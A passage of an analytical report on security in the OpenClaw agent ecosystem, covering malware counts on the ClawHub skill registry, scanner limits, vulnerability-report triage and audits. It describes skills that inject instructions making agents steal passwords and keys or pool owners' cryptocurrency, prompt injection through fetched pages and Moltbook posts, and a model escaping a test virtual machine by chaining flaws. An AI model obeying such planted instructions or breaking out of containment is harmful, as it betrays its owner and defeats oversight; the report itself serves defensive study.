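The security company Snyk (2026) reported a much larger number. It scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh, and found at least one security flaw, of any severity, in 1,467 of them. A skill could be counted because its author had accidentally left a key in the text, or because it fetched web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. Many skills exist only to fetch pages. Snyk found critical problems in 534 skills, and its human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues,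 2026), the research version of the report, also gives 76. Snyk's headline nevertheless refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", about 19 times the confirmed number.

The same headline gives 36% as the share of skills with prompt injection, but Snyk's results table gives 2.6% for ClawHub. The 36% is again the share of skills with any flaw.

Snyk's count of 76 is also far below Koi's 341, although the scans were only days apart. ClawHub may have removed some of the skills Koi flagged before Snyk's scan, and Snyk's staff reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand, so 76 is best read as a minimum. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a third early estimate, from Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads.

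*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues), a joint study by the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, is the most recent large count. It covers 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May 2026 and includes the registry's own verdict on each. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced these verdicts, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as established fact.

| Date (2026) | Who counted | Skills examined | Result | What it counts |
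|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | malicious, confirmed by a researcher |
| 5 February | Snyk | 3,984 | 1,467 | any security flaw |
| 5 February | Snyk | 3,984 | 534 | at least one critical problem |
| 5 February | Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | malicious, confirmed by a person |
| 5 February | VPNCentral | not stated | 1,184 | packages linked to 12 accounts |
| 16 February | Koi | over 10,700 | 824 | malicious |
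| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 25,504 | "suspicious", by automated verdict |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | "malicious", by automated verdict |

Some of the fall from 12% to 0.3% is probably real improvement, but the May count leaves out skills that ClawHub had already deleted and any that the automated review missed. VPNCentral's figure of 1,184 is hard to reconcile with the others, since it would be nearly a third of everything Snyk could find on the same date. It may include repeated uploads or packages that ClawHub had already taken down.

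### ClawHub's scanners and moderators

Early reports, including Koi's, led OpenClaw to partner with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and a Gemini model summarises what it does, including any instructions that might push an agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case the verdict changes.

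The announcement also said scanning was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions written in plain language don't match any known virus. OpenClaw appointed O'Reilly, who had recently embarrassed the registry, as its lead security adviser.

ClawHub later added ClawScan, an automated review that weighs the scanners' results together with a skill's origin and history. In June it added SkillSpector, an Nvidia tool that looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. At the same time, OpenClaw announced that every skill would come with a Skill Card stating what the skill does and where it came from. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* that ClawHub verifies the card itself and doesn't rely on the publisher's description.

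These systems also flag honest authors. Steinberger reported in spring 2026 that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, and that around 460 of them, about two thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the OpenClaw registry had wrongly marked as suspicious. These appeals don't show the scanner's error rate because they leave out authors who didn't appeal. Authors have little reason to appeal if people can still download their skills, and 460 is less than 2% of the skills marked suspicious at the end of May.

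Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and identified five other harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two delivered password-stealing software using much the same trick as ClawHavoc. The security company JFrog had publicly described another in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the associated accounts.

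The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards products that earned its author a commission. The other got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before everyone else. An antivirus program would find no malware signature to match in either, and a person might need to understand the business model to see the harm.

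The security company Trail of Bits then tested the scanners with deliberately malicious skills. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that these skills got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh, and that three of the four skills took less than an hour to devise and build. Attackers can test a skill on the same scanner and revise it until it passes. Trail of Bits did praise ClawHub for accepting only certain file types, which rules out many attacks without restricting honest authors much.

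### An illustration of what a scanner can do

These numbers are invented to show how a scanner's errors add up. Suppose a registry has 20,000 skills, of which 2% are malicious. The scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Harmless | 980 | 18,620 | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,360 | 18,640 | 20,000 |

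Only 28% of the skills the scanner flags are malicious, because harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones and the scanner flags some of them by mistake. Even so, avoiding everything it flags lowers the chance that a randomly chosen skill is malicious from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 930.

If 0.3% of skills are malicious, roughly the share suggested by ClawHub's own verdicts for May, the same scanner catches 57 of 60 malicious skills and raises 997 false alarms, so just over 5% of its flags are correct. A lower malicious share makes the registry safer but also makes each flag less likely to be correct. The proportion of correct flags is therefore a poor measure of safety and mainly shows how much work moderators will have.

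The real figures are similar. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 of the skills in the May study, and ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious" for 150 of those, about 3%, and "suspicious" for another 3,228. The study uses "suspicious" to mean that a person should review the skill before trusting it, and some of these skills may deserve that warning. But ClawHub applied the label to 38% of all skills, and owners who see it that often will probably stop paying attention, as people do with approval requests.

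Adding more scanners has limited benefit because they often disagree about which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of three scanners, and all three agreed on just 468. Blocking every flagged skill would remove more than half the registry, while blocking only those flagged by all three would let most of the bad skills through.

The study attributes the scanners' disagreement to differences in what they examine, citing as evidence that VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector only 7%. This comparison is unfair to SkillSpector, which had results for only 14 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all 14.

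The 95% is the least realistic number in the illustration, because it would hold only if attackers didn't adapt. Snyk reports that its critical-level checks caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Snyk based those checks on malicious skills it had already seen, so they may do worse on new ones. A sample of 100 skills is also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%, which would mean nearly 600 wrong flags in the illustration.

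### Checks on authors, packages and permissions

Since a few accounts uploaded many of the early malicious skills, the easiest check to add is on publishers. Requiring a week-old GitHub account only delays an attacker by a week. If ClawHub had also limited new accounts to five skills in their first month, the 12 accounts that VPNCentral describes could have published at most 60 packages in that time instead of 1,184. The limit would have affected few honest beginners. Requiring proof of legal identity would deter more attackers, but it would also exclude people who publish under a pseudonym, and OpenClaw describes the registry as open by default.

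Users also need to know who really made an add-on. In June, Manifold Security, a security company, found third-party add-ons on ClawHub with names that began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", as if the project had made them. Underhill (2026) covers the problem in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. A machine-written DoNews item, *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, gives the count as 23 of 1,508. It also reports that there was no evidence of malicious code, and that ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June and had removed the add-ons by 19 June. A registry can easily control a few official names, and doing so prevents a mistake that even careful users could make.

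A known author can still publish a risky skill. An OpenClaw maintainer wrote a skill for controlling Roku televisions, and ClawHub marked it as suspicious because it could also take commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose. Koc and colleagues regard it as a genuine tool with poor disclosure.

A digital signature lets the user's computer confirm that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. This would protect users if someone tampered with the registry's files, but it wouldn't have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers could have signed their own malware. As of 31 May, signing was only a proposal at ClawHub.

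A package can contain a validly signed program and still be malicious. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign against users of coding agents in which fake copies of popular skills included a genuine, correctly signed program from the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file supplied alongside it. The security company AIR counted 487 public code repositories still carrying the malware on 26 November. Most were forks of other copies, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had changed them with a stolen GitHub token. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

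A skill can also become malicious after people trust it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers copied existing skills, waited until the copies had many installs, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installs, a count of installations rather than people. Vercel, which runs the registry, removed the skills, but anyone who had installed them still had to delete their own copies.

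Trail of Bits advises people to keep to a specific version of each skill and to control who can update it. Doing this would have kept the harmless version in place, but it also means missing security fixes. The advice also doesn't help with skills that fetch their instructions from the internet each time they run. The false financial adviser that Unit 42 described worked like this, so its author could change its recommendations without publishing a new version. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills download and act on outside content in this way. A signature or review of these skills doesn't cover what they download later.

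Declared permissions would help most against crude deception. Even a beginner would see that a weather tool has no reason to read the agent's settings file. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub already compares what a skill declares with what it appears to do. But a declaration doesn't restrict a skill unless the framework enforces it. An OpenClaw skill uses the agent's own tools and inherits all the agent's permissions, so the gateway would need to restrict those tools whenever a skill was in use. That is difficult when the instructions of several skills are in the same conversation. Until the gateway can do this, a sandbox around the whole agent is a cruder but more dependable limit.

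Human reviewers can recognise a dishonest business or judge whether an odd-looking script has an innocent explanation. Trail of Bits gives the example of Anthropic's own skills for Office documents, which use a technique that would look very suspicious in a stranger's work. But there are many skills to review. At 15 minutes each, checking the 1,360 flagged skills in the illustration would take 340 hours. Reviewers would clear the 980 harmless ones, but the 20 malicious skills that the scanner passed would still be available. By early February, authors were submitting more than 500 skills a day, enough to occupy about 16 full-time reviewers, not counting new versions of old skills.

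ClawHub could instead have people review a few hundred of the most-used skills and show those to beginners first. Most users would find what they need there, and everyone else could still publish. The registry would have to choose the skills carefully, because O'Reilly showed how easily someone could fake popularity. Trail of Bits strongly discourages using ClawHub or similar marketplaces for any agent in a sensitive setting, and recommends that organisations keep their own approved collections. This is sound advice for a company with security staff, but a freelancer is more likely to use whatever the registry shows first.

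OpenClaw does not by default publish vulnerabilities in the hosted service of the ClawHub registry, though it makes exceptions when there is evidence of real harm or when users need to act. This policy does little to reduce users' protection, because the project can fix such flaws centrally. But it makes it hard for outside researchers to tell whether problems like the false download counts are becoming rarer.

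### Cline and Moltbook

Someone can also install OpenClaw on a computer without the owner's consent. In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent that developers install through npm. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw.

ClawHub's checks didn't apply, because the attacker used no skill and didn't need to alter OpenClaw. A malware scan would have found a popular, legitimate program. A new installation of OpenClaw can do little until someone connects a model and accounts, which probably limited the harm. But owners who don't know they have the program won't update it, and anyone who later gains access to the machine could make use of it.

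OpenClaw's maintainers could hardly have prevented this, since its licence and npm both allow anyone to install the package. The better protection was Cline's control over who could publish its releases. A signature would have helped only if the attacker had been unable to sign as Cline. Developers could also set npm to block installation scripts unless they approve them, although some legitimate packages need these scripts.

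Attackers could have exploited the Moltbook exposure without getting anyone to install anything. An owner who had reviewed every skill on the computer could still have lost control of the agent's Moltbook account, because its key was in the open database that Wiz found. By changing posts, an attacker could also have delivered a prompt injection to other people's agents.

An owner can limit the harm from a stolen key by using a separate key for each outside service, each giving access to that service alone. The owner can then cancel a stolen key without interrupting the agent's other work. The owner can also block an agent that reads public posts from opening private files.

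## Receiving and sorting vulnerability reports

Ethiack and Cyera privately reported the flaws they found in OpenClaw to its maintainers, who fixed them. But of the more than 1,300 reports the project had received by the end of April 2026, the maintainers had rejected over half.

### From a private report to an advisory

One early flaw in OpenClaw went through all the usual steps. Owners could list the people allowed to command the agent through Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat program. OpenClaw accepted a sender if either their permanent account ID or their display name matched the list. Anyone can change their display name, so a stranger could get past the list by taking an approved person's name. AISLE, a company that sells AI bug-finding, reported the flaw. *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* (Fort) lists it among 15 that the company had reported by mid-February.

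The reporter first describes the flaw privately, so that attackers can't read about it before a fix exists. OpenClaw asks reporters for eight things, including the affected part of the program, steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration of harm and advice on a fix. A maintainer then tries to reproduce the flaw on the latest version, which may already contain a fix.

Next, the maintainer decides whether the flaw lets someone cross a trust boundary. Getting past the list of approved people counts, because the list is a documented barrier. OpenClaw does not count planting false notes in the agent's memory files, reasoning that anyone who can edit those files already has the owner's access. This reasoning is doubtful, because the agent can edit them too, and a prompt injection can influence the agent.

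The maintainers fixed the Nextcloud flaw just by removing the code that let the gateway accept display names. A similar flaw on Telegram took more work. Owners had listed friends by username, but a person can give up a username and a stranger can then claim it. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, found that OpenClaw's automated tests checked that username matching worked as an intended feature. The maintainers reversed the test and added a repair command that replaces usernames in old settings with permanent ID numbers. Without that command, the fix would have locked out people the owner had approved.

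The project then releases the fixed version and publishes an advisory crediting the person who found the flaw. Credit is the only reward because OpenClaw has no budget to pay for reports.

### OpenClaw's figures to the end of April

OpenClaw has published totals for the reports it received through GitHub from 10 January to 30 April 2026. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
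|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published as advisories | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |

The 28 reports in neither group were probably still under review or waiting for a release.

The project received about 12 reports a day. Steinberger wrote that the old process, in which everyone stopped to deal with a report, was annoying five times a year and broke down at fifteen times a day. If each report took one hour, the 1,309 reports would have occupied two people full time for 16 weeks. An hour is probably an underestimate. At curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, checking a report takes between hours and several days and usually involves several people, according to its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (*From suspicion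 to published curl CVE*, 2025).

Steinberger concluded that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. Reporters do exaggerate, and in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. But the 87% may also reflect how maintainers handle the labels. If they lower the severity of a real but exaggerated report before publishing it, it no longer counts as critical, while a rejected report keeps the label its author chose. This would make the reports submitted as critical look less reliable than they were.

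### Poor reports or a narrow definition

A project can reject most of its reports because the reports are bad, because it defines a vulnerability narrowly, or both. Steinberger's examples include "plugins execute code" and the complaint that someone who already has the gateway's token can do bad things, both of which nearly any maintainer would close. But OpenClaw also closes reports of prompt injections that leak private files, unless the attack also gets past a documented barrier, even though such reports may be accurate and describe serious harm.

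Some of the 746 may belong to neither kind. OpenClaw warns that it may close reports as invalid if they lack a required part, such as the exact location of the fault in the code, so a true but incomplete report could count as invalid. The totals also don't count duplicates separately, so the closed reports may include repeat reports of real flaws.

OpenClaw accepts a larger share of reports than curl does. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a machine-written summary of a post by Stenberg from April 2026, puts curl's confirmed share at about 15% to 16%. OpenClaw's code was only months old, while curl's was nearly 30 years old, so reporters had many more real flaws to find in OpenClaw. The higher share therefore doesn't show that OpenClaw's maintainers are more lenient.

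Independent reviewers could test the explanations by reading a random sample of the rejected reports and checking whether the behaviour each one describes happens, and whether it could harm an owner who kept the default settings. The reports are poor if most of the behaviour never happens, and the definition is narrow if much of it happens and is harmful. If the reviewers read 100 of the 746 reports and found 10 that described real harm, that would suggest about 75 such reports in total, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 130.

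It would also help to know how many rejected reports the maintainers later reopened, and how acceptance varies with the reporter's skill. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), also a machine-written summary, offers a little evidence on skill: a later review by Trail of Bits produced 24 confirmed flaws from 27 private advisories. So experts can satisfy OpenClaw's rules, which suggests that poor reports explain many of the rejections. But reviewers working with the project probably use its definition, so their success can't show that the definition is reasonable.

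Outsiders can't do the sampling without the rejected reports. curl moved its reporting to GitHub at the end of January 2026 and left a month later. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) complained that GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports or to label them for later statistics. OpenClaw uses the same system, but it could still publish how many reports it closes for each reason, which would at least separate incomplete and duplicate reports from those that describe expected behaviour.

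### What researchers found in the public record

Suwansathit and colleagues first released their study in March, and its April version covers 470 advisories dated 31 January to 15 April. They sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw at fault and by the stage of an attack where the flaw would be useful. For selected cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
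|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messages from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway, which connects all the other parts, had the most advisories rated critical or high, with 7 and 47.

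Several advisories can come from the same mistake. Thirteen of them, spread over several chat apps, came from the decision to trust a name that people can change. The developers had written each chat connection separately, with its own check. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13. When a maintainer confirms a report like this, looking for the same error in the other connections is probably more useful than moving on to the next report in the queue.

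The dates and totals suggest that the 470 are advisories OpenClaw had published. If so, they had passed the maintainers' own test, and the study can't show whether the maintainers wrongly rejected other reports. Only 11 of the advisories (2.3%) concern the text that the model reads, partly because the definition of a vulnerability excludes prompt injection on its own. That figure doesn't measure the share of OpenClaw's risk that comes from prompt injection.

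Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the first 73 advisories to a coordinated audit. Fort's count of the credits on them makes this unlikely, because AISLE is credited with 15, the next most active reporter with nine, and many other people with the rest. Much of their detailed analysis also still uses counts from an earlier version with 190 advisories.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) avoided the maintainers' filter by using public complaints. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 security-labelled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. Two language models picked out 1,218 possibly relevant posts. Two reviewers then separately judged each of these posts and the GitHub issues, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete security concern.

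The reviewers then labelled each item using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They assigned 521 labels of 59 types, 329 to the Reddit posts and 192 to the GitHub issues. Problems with access and permissions made up 35% of the labels, exposed information 18%, injection 17%, and unsafe execution (such as installing a malicious skill) 12%. The rest concerned passwords and keys, network settings, uncontrolled resource use, and poor monitoring.

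The figure of 521 is not a count of distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities, because one post can receive several labels, several posts can describe the same flaw, and Akhond and colleagues did not test whether the reported problems were exploitable. The study could also have missed relevant posts. Checks on several hundred of the roughly 24,000 posts that the models discarded found no mistakes, but if the models were wrong about 0.5% of the discarded posts, the study missed about 120, compared with the 162 it kept.

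The reviewers dropped half of the GitHub issues with a security label because those issues did not describe a concrete security concern. This is outside support for Steinberger's complaint about poor reports, but it is weak because a label on a public issue means less than a private report to the security team.

Although the two studies used different sources, both found that the largest problem was failures in deciding who may do what. Fort noticed the same pattern in AISLE's much smaller set. The most serious flaw AISLE reported, with a severity score of 9.4, let an anonymous phone caller get past the list of approved callers and reach the agent's tools.

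### AI-written reports and curl's bounty

In September 2025 the curl project was receiving three or four security reports a week, and its seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. The project paid a bounty for real vulnerabilities, which by then attracted many fabricated reports generated by language models. These reports sounded technical and mentioned real parts of the code, so someone had to check them before rejecting them.

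curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that paying for reports had created "too strong incentives" to hunt for flaws and even to invent them. The number of reports fell substantially at first, but Stenberg wasn't sure whether this was due to the missing money or the move to GitHub.

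The relief was short. By late May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg called their quality "way higher than ever before" in a post that Willison quotes in *26th May 2026* (2026). On 22 October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months had involved AI, and they were typically accurate, though far too long. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October mentions about ten reports a day.

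Better reports created a different problem because an accurate report usually requires a fix, whereas a maintainer can close an invented one once someone has shown that it is false. Many of the new reports describe combinations of settings that no real user would choose, which AI tools find because they can try combinations endlessly. Stenberg thinks the tools are still bad at judging whether a bug is also a vulnerability, though he adds that human reporters are bad at this too.

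OpenClaw launched in the middle of this change. Steinberger cites curl's experience to explain why his project received so many bad reports. The comparison is fair for January, but it would poorly explain a high rejection rate in late 2026, when most of the reports curl rejects describe real bugs.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders use its strongest models to find and repair flaws in widely used software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, examines the results Anthropic had published by 2 November.

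| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | all findings |
| 7,349 | findings with an entry in Anthropic's public ledger |
| 1,654 | ledger entries marked as duplicates |
| 419 | ledger entries that Anthropic withdrew |
| 217 | ledger entries marked as fixed |

The 217 fixes are better compared with the number of findings sent to maintainers, because maintainers can't fix what they haven't heard about. VulnCheck instead compares them with the total and calls them a "staggering failure". The gap is large, but that total seems to count candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as everything Claude suspects before anyone checks it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 findings in the ledger had reached maintainers. On those figures, about 4% of the findings sent to maintainers were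 marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600. This mostly reflects Anthropic's bookkeeping, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own. VulnCheck also takes the rise as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but the definition doesn't support that reading. VulnCheck's comparison of findings and fixes is better supported. In the two months after 8 September, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, which shows that finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them.

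Checking was also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic therefore introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review to projects that request them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) states that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

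curl joined in late October, after Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in it. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final verdicts, which replace the partial count in VulnCheck's article. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last was completely wrong.

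Anthropic claims a true positive rate of 94.2% on its dashboard, while curl confirmed only 11% of its batch. The gap is almost entirely due to what each counts. Anthropic's rate is the share of findings that outside security firms reviewed and judged to be real, including duplicates and problems the maintainers chose not to fix. Of curl's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine problem in the code, but curl considered 36 of those to be bugs rather than vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's 57% could reflect a similar disagreement, but nobody outside the project can tell without the closed reports.

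### Proposals for reducing the work

A project can publish a threat model so that reporters know in advance what it will accept. OpenClaw does this in its security policy, which Steinberger describes as a triage tool. A threat model saves the most time when it includes examples of past decisions that reporters can compare with their own findings. But people can meet its requirements only if it stays fairly stable, and Fort complained in February that OpenClaw's security model was "still being written" while companies were already using the program.

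Reporters could also send a tested fix, ideally with an automated test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The maintainer can then run the test to confirm both the flaw and the repair. OpenClaw already gives low priority to reports without advice on a fix, and Ethiack supplied a proposed fix for the one-click flaw within a day. AI tools have made such fixes quick to write, but not reliable. Some of Anthropic's proposed patches for curl were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work out the repair. The completely wrong report suggested a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. I would therefore read reports with a tested fix first, but not reject a serious report for lacking one.

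Stenberg found that GitHub's private copies of a project couldn't run its automated tests, so maintainers had to test a fix by hand or reveal it early.

Steinberger wants the security industry to give more credit for repairs, so that "I found and fixed a vulnerability in OpenClaw" counts for more than filing the report with the scariest title. AISLE's article, for example, ranks reporters by the number and severity of their advisories, even though the company also helped to fix what it found. An advisory could name the author of the fix as prominently as the finder. This would take almost no effort, and it matters more now that curl has kept receiving reports without offering a bounty.

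Paid triage would directly address the shortage of time, since most OpenClaw maintainers have other jobs. Anthropic uses outside security firms to check Claude's findings before maintainers see them. This spares volunteers many false alarms, but Anthropic's backlog shows how quickly such firms can fall behind. Maintainers also can't use much of the available support to pay reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for using Claude, compared with $4 million in earlier direct donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can help find flaws and draft repairs, but they are less useful for deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability, which Stenberg thinks AI tools still do badly.

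### When a project judges its own reports

Researchers object that maintainers benefit from rejecting reports, because it saves them work and keeps the project's list of vulnerabilities shorter. Stenberg is unusually open about wanting to save work. He wrote in October that he aimed to decline more reports because the flaws they describe hurt no real users, and curl has gradually raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. He has good reasons, since every CVE makes work for people all over the world. Even so, some of the reports curl rejected in November might have been accepted a year earlier.

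Maintainers can also change their minds about what counts as a vulnerability. Matching Telegram usernames was a tested feature of OpenClaw until the maintainers ruled it a flaw. Before then, they could reasonably have told anyone who objected that the program was working as designed.

OpenClaw also excludes reports that depend on exposing the gateway to the public internet or on using the program in ways its documentation advises against. Security companies found tens of thousands of exposed gateways, so a lot of real use falls outside the policy. Akhond and colleagues argue that protection should be built into the agent rather than left to its users, and call for transparent triage.

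Maintainers can fairly reply that they know the code best and that an outside judge would face just as many reports. Stenberg explains that the CVE system also has an appeals process, and that if a project refuses to give a real vulnerability an identifier, someone else will. The curl project therefore decided against dismissing all low-severity reports. But an appeal takes effort, and a volunteer who reported a flaw in good faith may not bother.

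curl has since gone further. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, describes how each report gets a label while the maintainers assess it, and how anyone can argue for a different verdict. The maintainers will reconsider if the argument is convincing. More people can now help with the repairs, and Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026 reports that volunteers were picking up public bug reports and returning with proposed fixes. Attackers can read the reports too, so they have longer to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. curl accepts this risk only for the less serious flaws.

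The same policy would be more dangerous for OpenClaw, because a flaw in its gateway can give an attacker control of the owner's computer, and many owners are slow to update. OpenClaw's maintainers could instead publish only the reports they have rejected, after removing any personal information. If they are right that these reports describe no vulnerability, attackers should learn little from them. If a rejected report seems too dangerous to publish, the maintainers should review it again.

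## Commissioning audits and reading their results

People who report vulnerabilities choose where to look, so a part of the program that interests nobody can go unchecked for months. A project can instead commission an audit, in which specialists search the code systematically. But people use "audit" for several kinds of test, and a good result in one is weak evidence of how the program would do in the others.

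| Test | What the testers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | read the source code | flaws in one version, and their causes | how the model behaves |
| Penetration test | try to break into a running system, with permission | that an attack works from start to finish | routes the testers didn't try |
| Behavioural test | give the agent risky tasks and record what it does | how one model and setup handle those tasks | other tasks and later models |
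| Automatic scan | run software that looks for known kinds of mistake | common errors, cheaply and often | unfamiliar flaws, and whether a finding is real |

In the case of the agent that renames invoices, someone reading the code could discover that the gateway still accepts commands from a person whose access the owner has withdrawn. They couldn't tell from the code whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

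A code audit also doesn't show how owners have configured the program. The security company CertiK analysed OpenClaw in March 2026 and found that bad configuration often matters as much as flaws in the code. OpenClaw has a command that checks an owner's settings and repairs some of them. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* describes an independent tool with 55 automated checks.

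### Why behaviour is harder to test than code

If the gateway's code has a flaw, the same attack will usually work every time, and a correct fix will stop it. But a model can refuse a request in one run and obey it in the next. If an agent follows a certain hidden instruction one time in ten, a tester who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing the agent obey, and would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it obey at least once.

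Audit results also go out of date when the model changes, and an OpenClaw owner can switch models in minutes. An unchanged sandbox that held an agent in February may fail to hold the same agent with a newer, more capable model. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine of the kind used to contain agents. It escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws.

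### The Trail of Bits review of OpenClaw

In September 2026 OpenClaw announced that Trail of Bits had completed a "broad" security audit of the project. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how such a review works. The engineers first ask the maintainers where help would be most useful, then search the code with OpenAI's models. An engineer reproduces each suspected flaw, compares it with the project's documentation and threat model, removes duplicates and reassesses its severity. The report goes to the maintainers only after these checks, often with a proposed fix. The maintainers decide which fixes to use and how to disclose the flaws. Trail of Bits normally offers a project one engineer for one week.

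The audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's machine-written summary of OpenClaw's post about it. None was critical, two were high severity, 16 were medium and six were low. Version 2026.8.1 (OpenClaw 2.0) fixed everything OpenClaw considered actionable, as did version 2026.7.33 for users on the slower monthly channel.

Several of the flaws had similar causes. In some, the gateway failed to carry permissions from one step to the next. For example, a colleague with permission only to read files might make a request that causes the agent to start a second job. If the read-only limit doesn't apply to the second job, that job may be able to change files.

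Other flaws arose because the program had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name might not apply when the program used another. The gateway also sometimes checked one file or action and then used a different one.

The last common cause was access that continued after the owner had revoked it. If the gateway checks permission only when a job starts, a person who has just lost access can still benefit from a job already running, and an OpenClaw run can last up to 48 hours. The audit's lesson was to check permission again while the job runs. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) describes a similar flaw from July, though it may not have come from the audit. The gateway could keep accepting an old secret used to verify messages from Slack or Zalo, two chat services, after the owner had replaced it.

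These are all ordinary authorization mistakes, which were also the largest problem in the studies of OpenClaw's advisories and users' complaints. None is prompt injection, which on its own falls outside the project's threat model.

### What 24 vulnerabilities say about the rest of the code

In February, ten of the 15 flaws that AISLE's AI system had found in OpenClaw were rated high or critical, according to Fort, compared with two of the 24 in the Trail of Bits review. The worst and easiest flaws had probably become rarer, but different people rated the two sets, and Trail of Bits makes a point of correcting exaggerated ratings.

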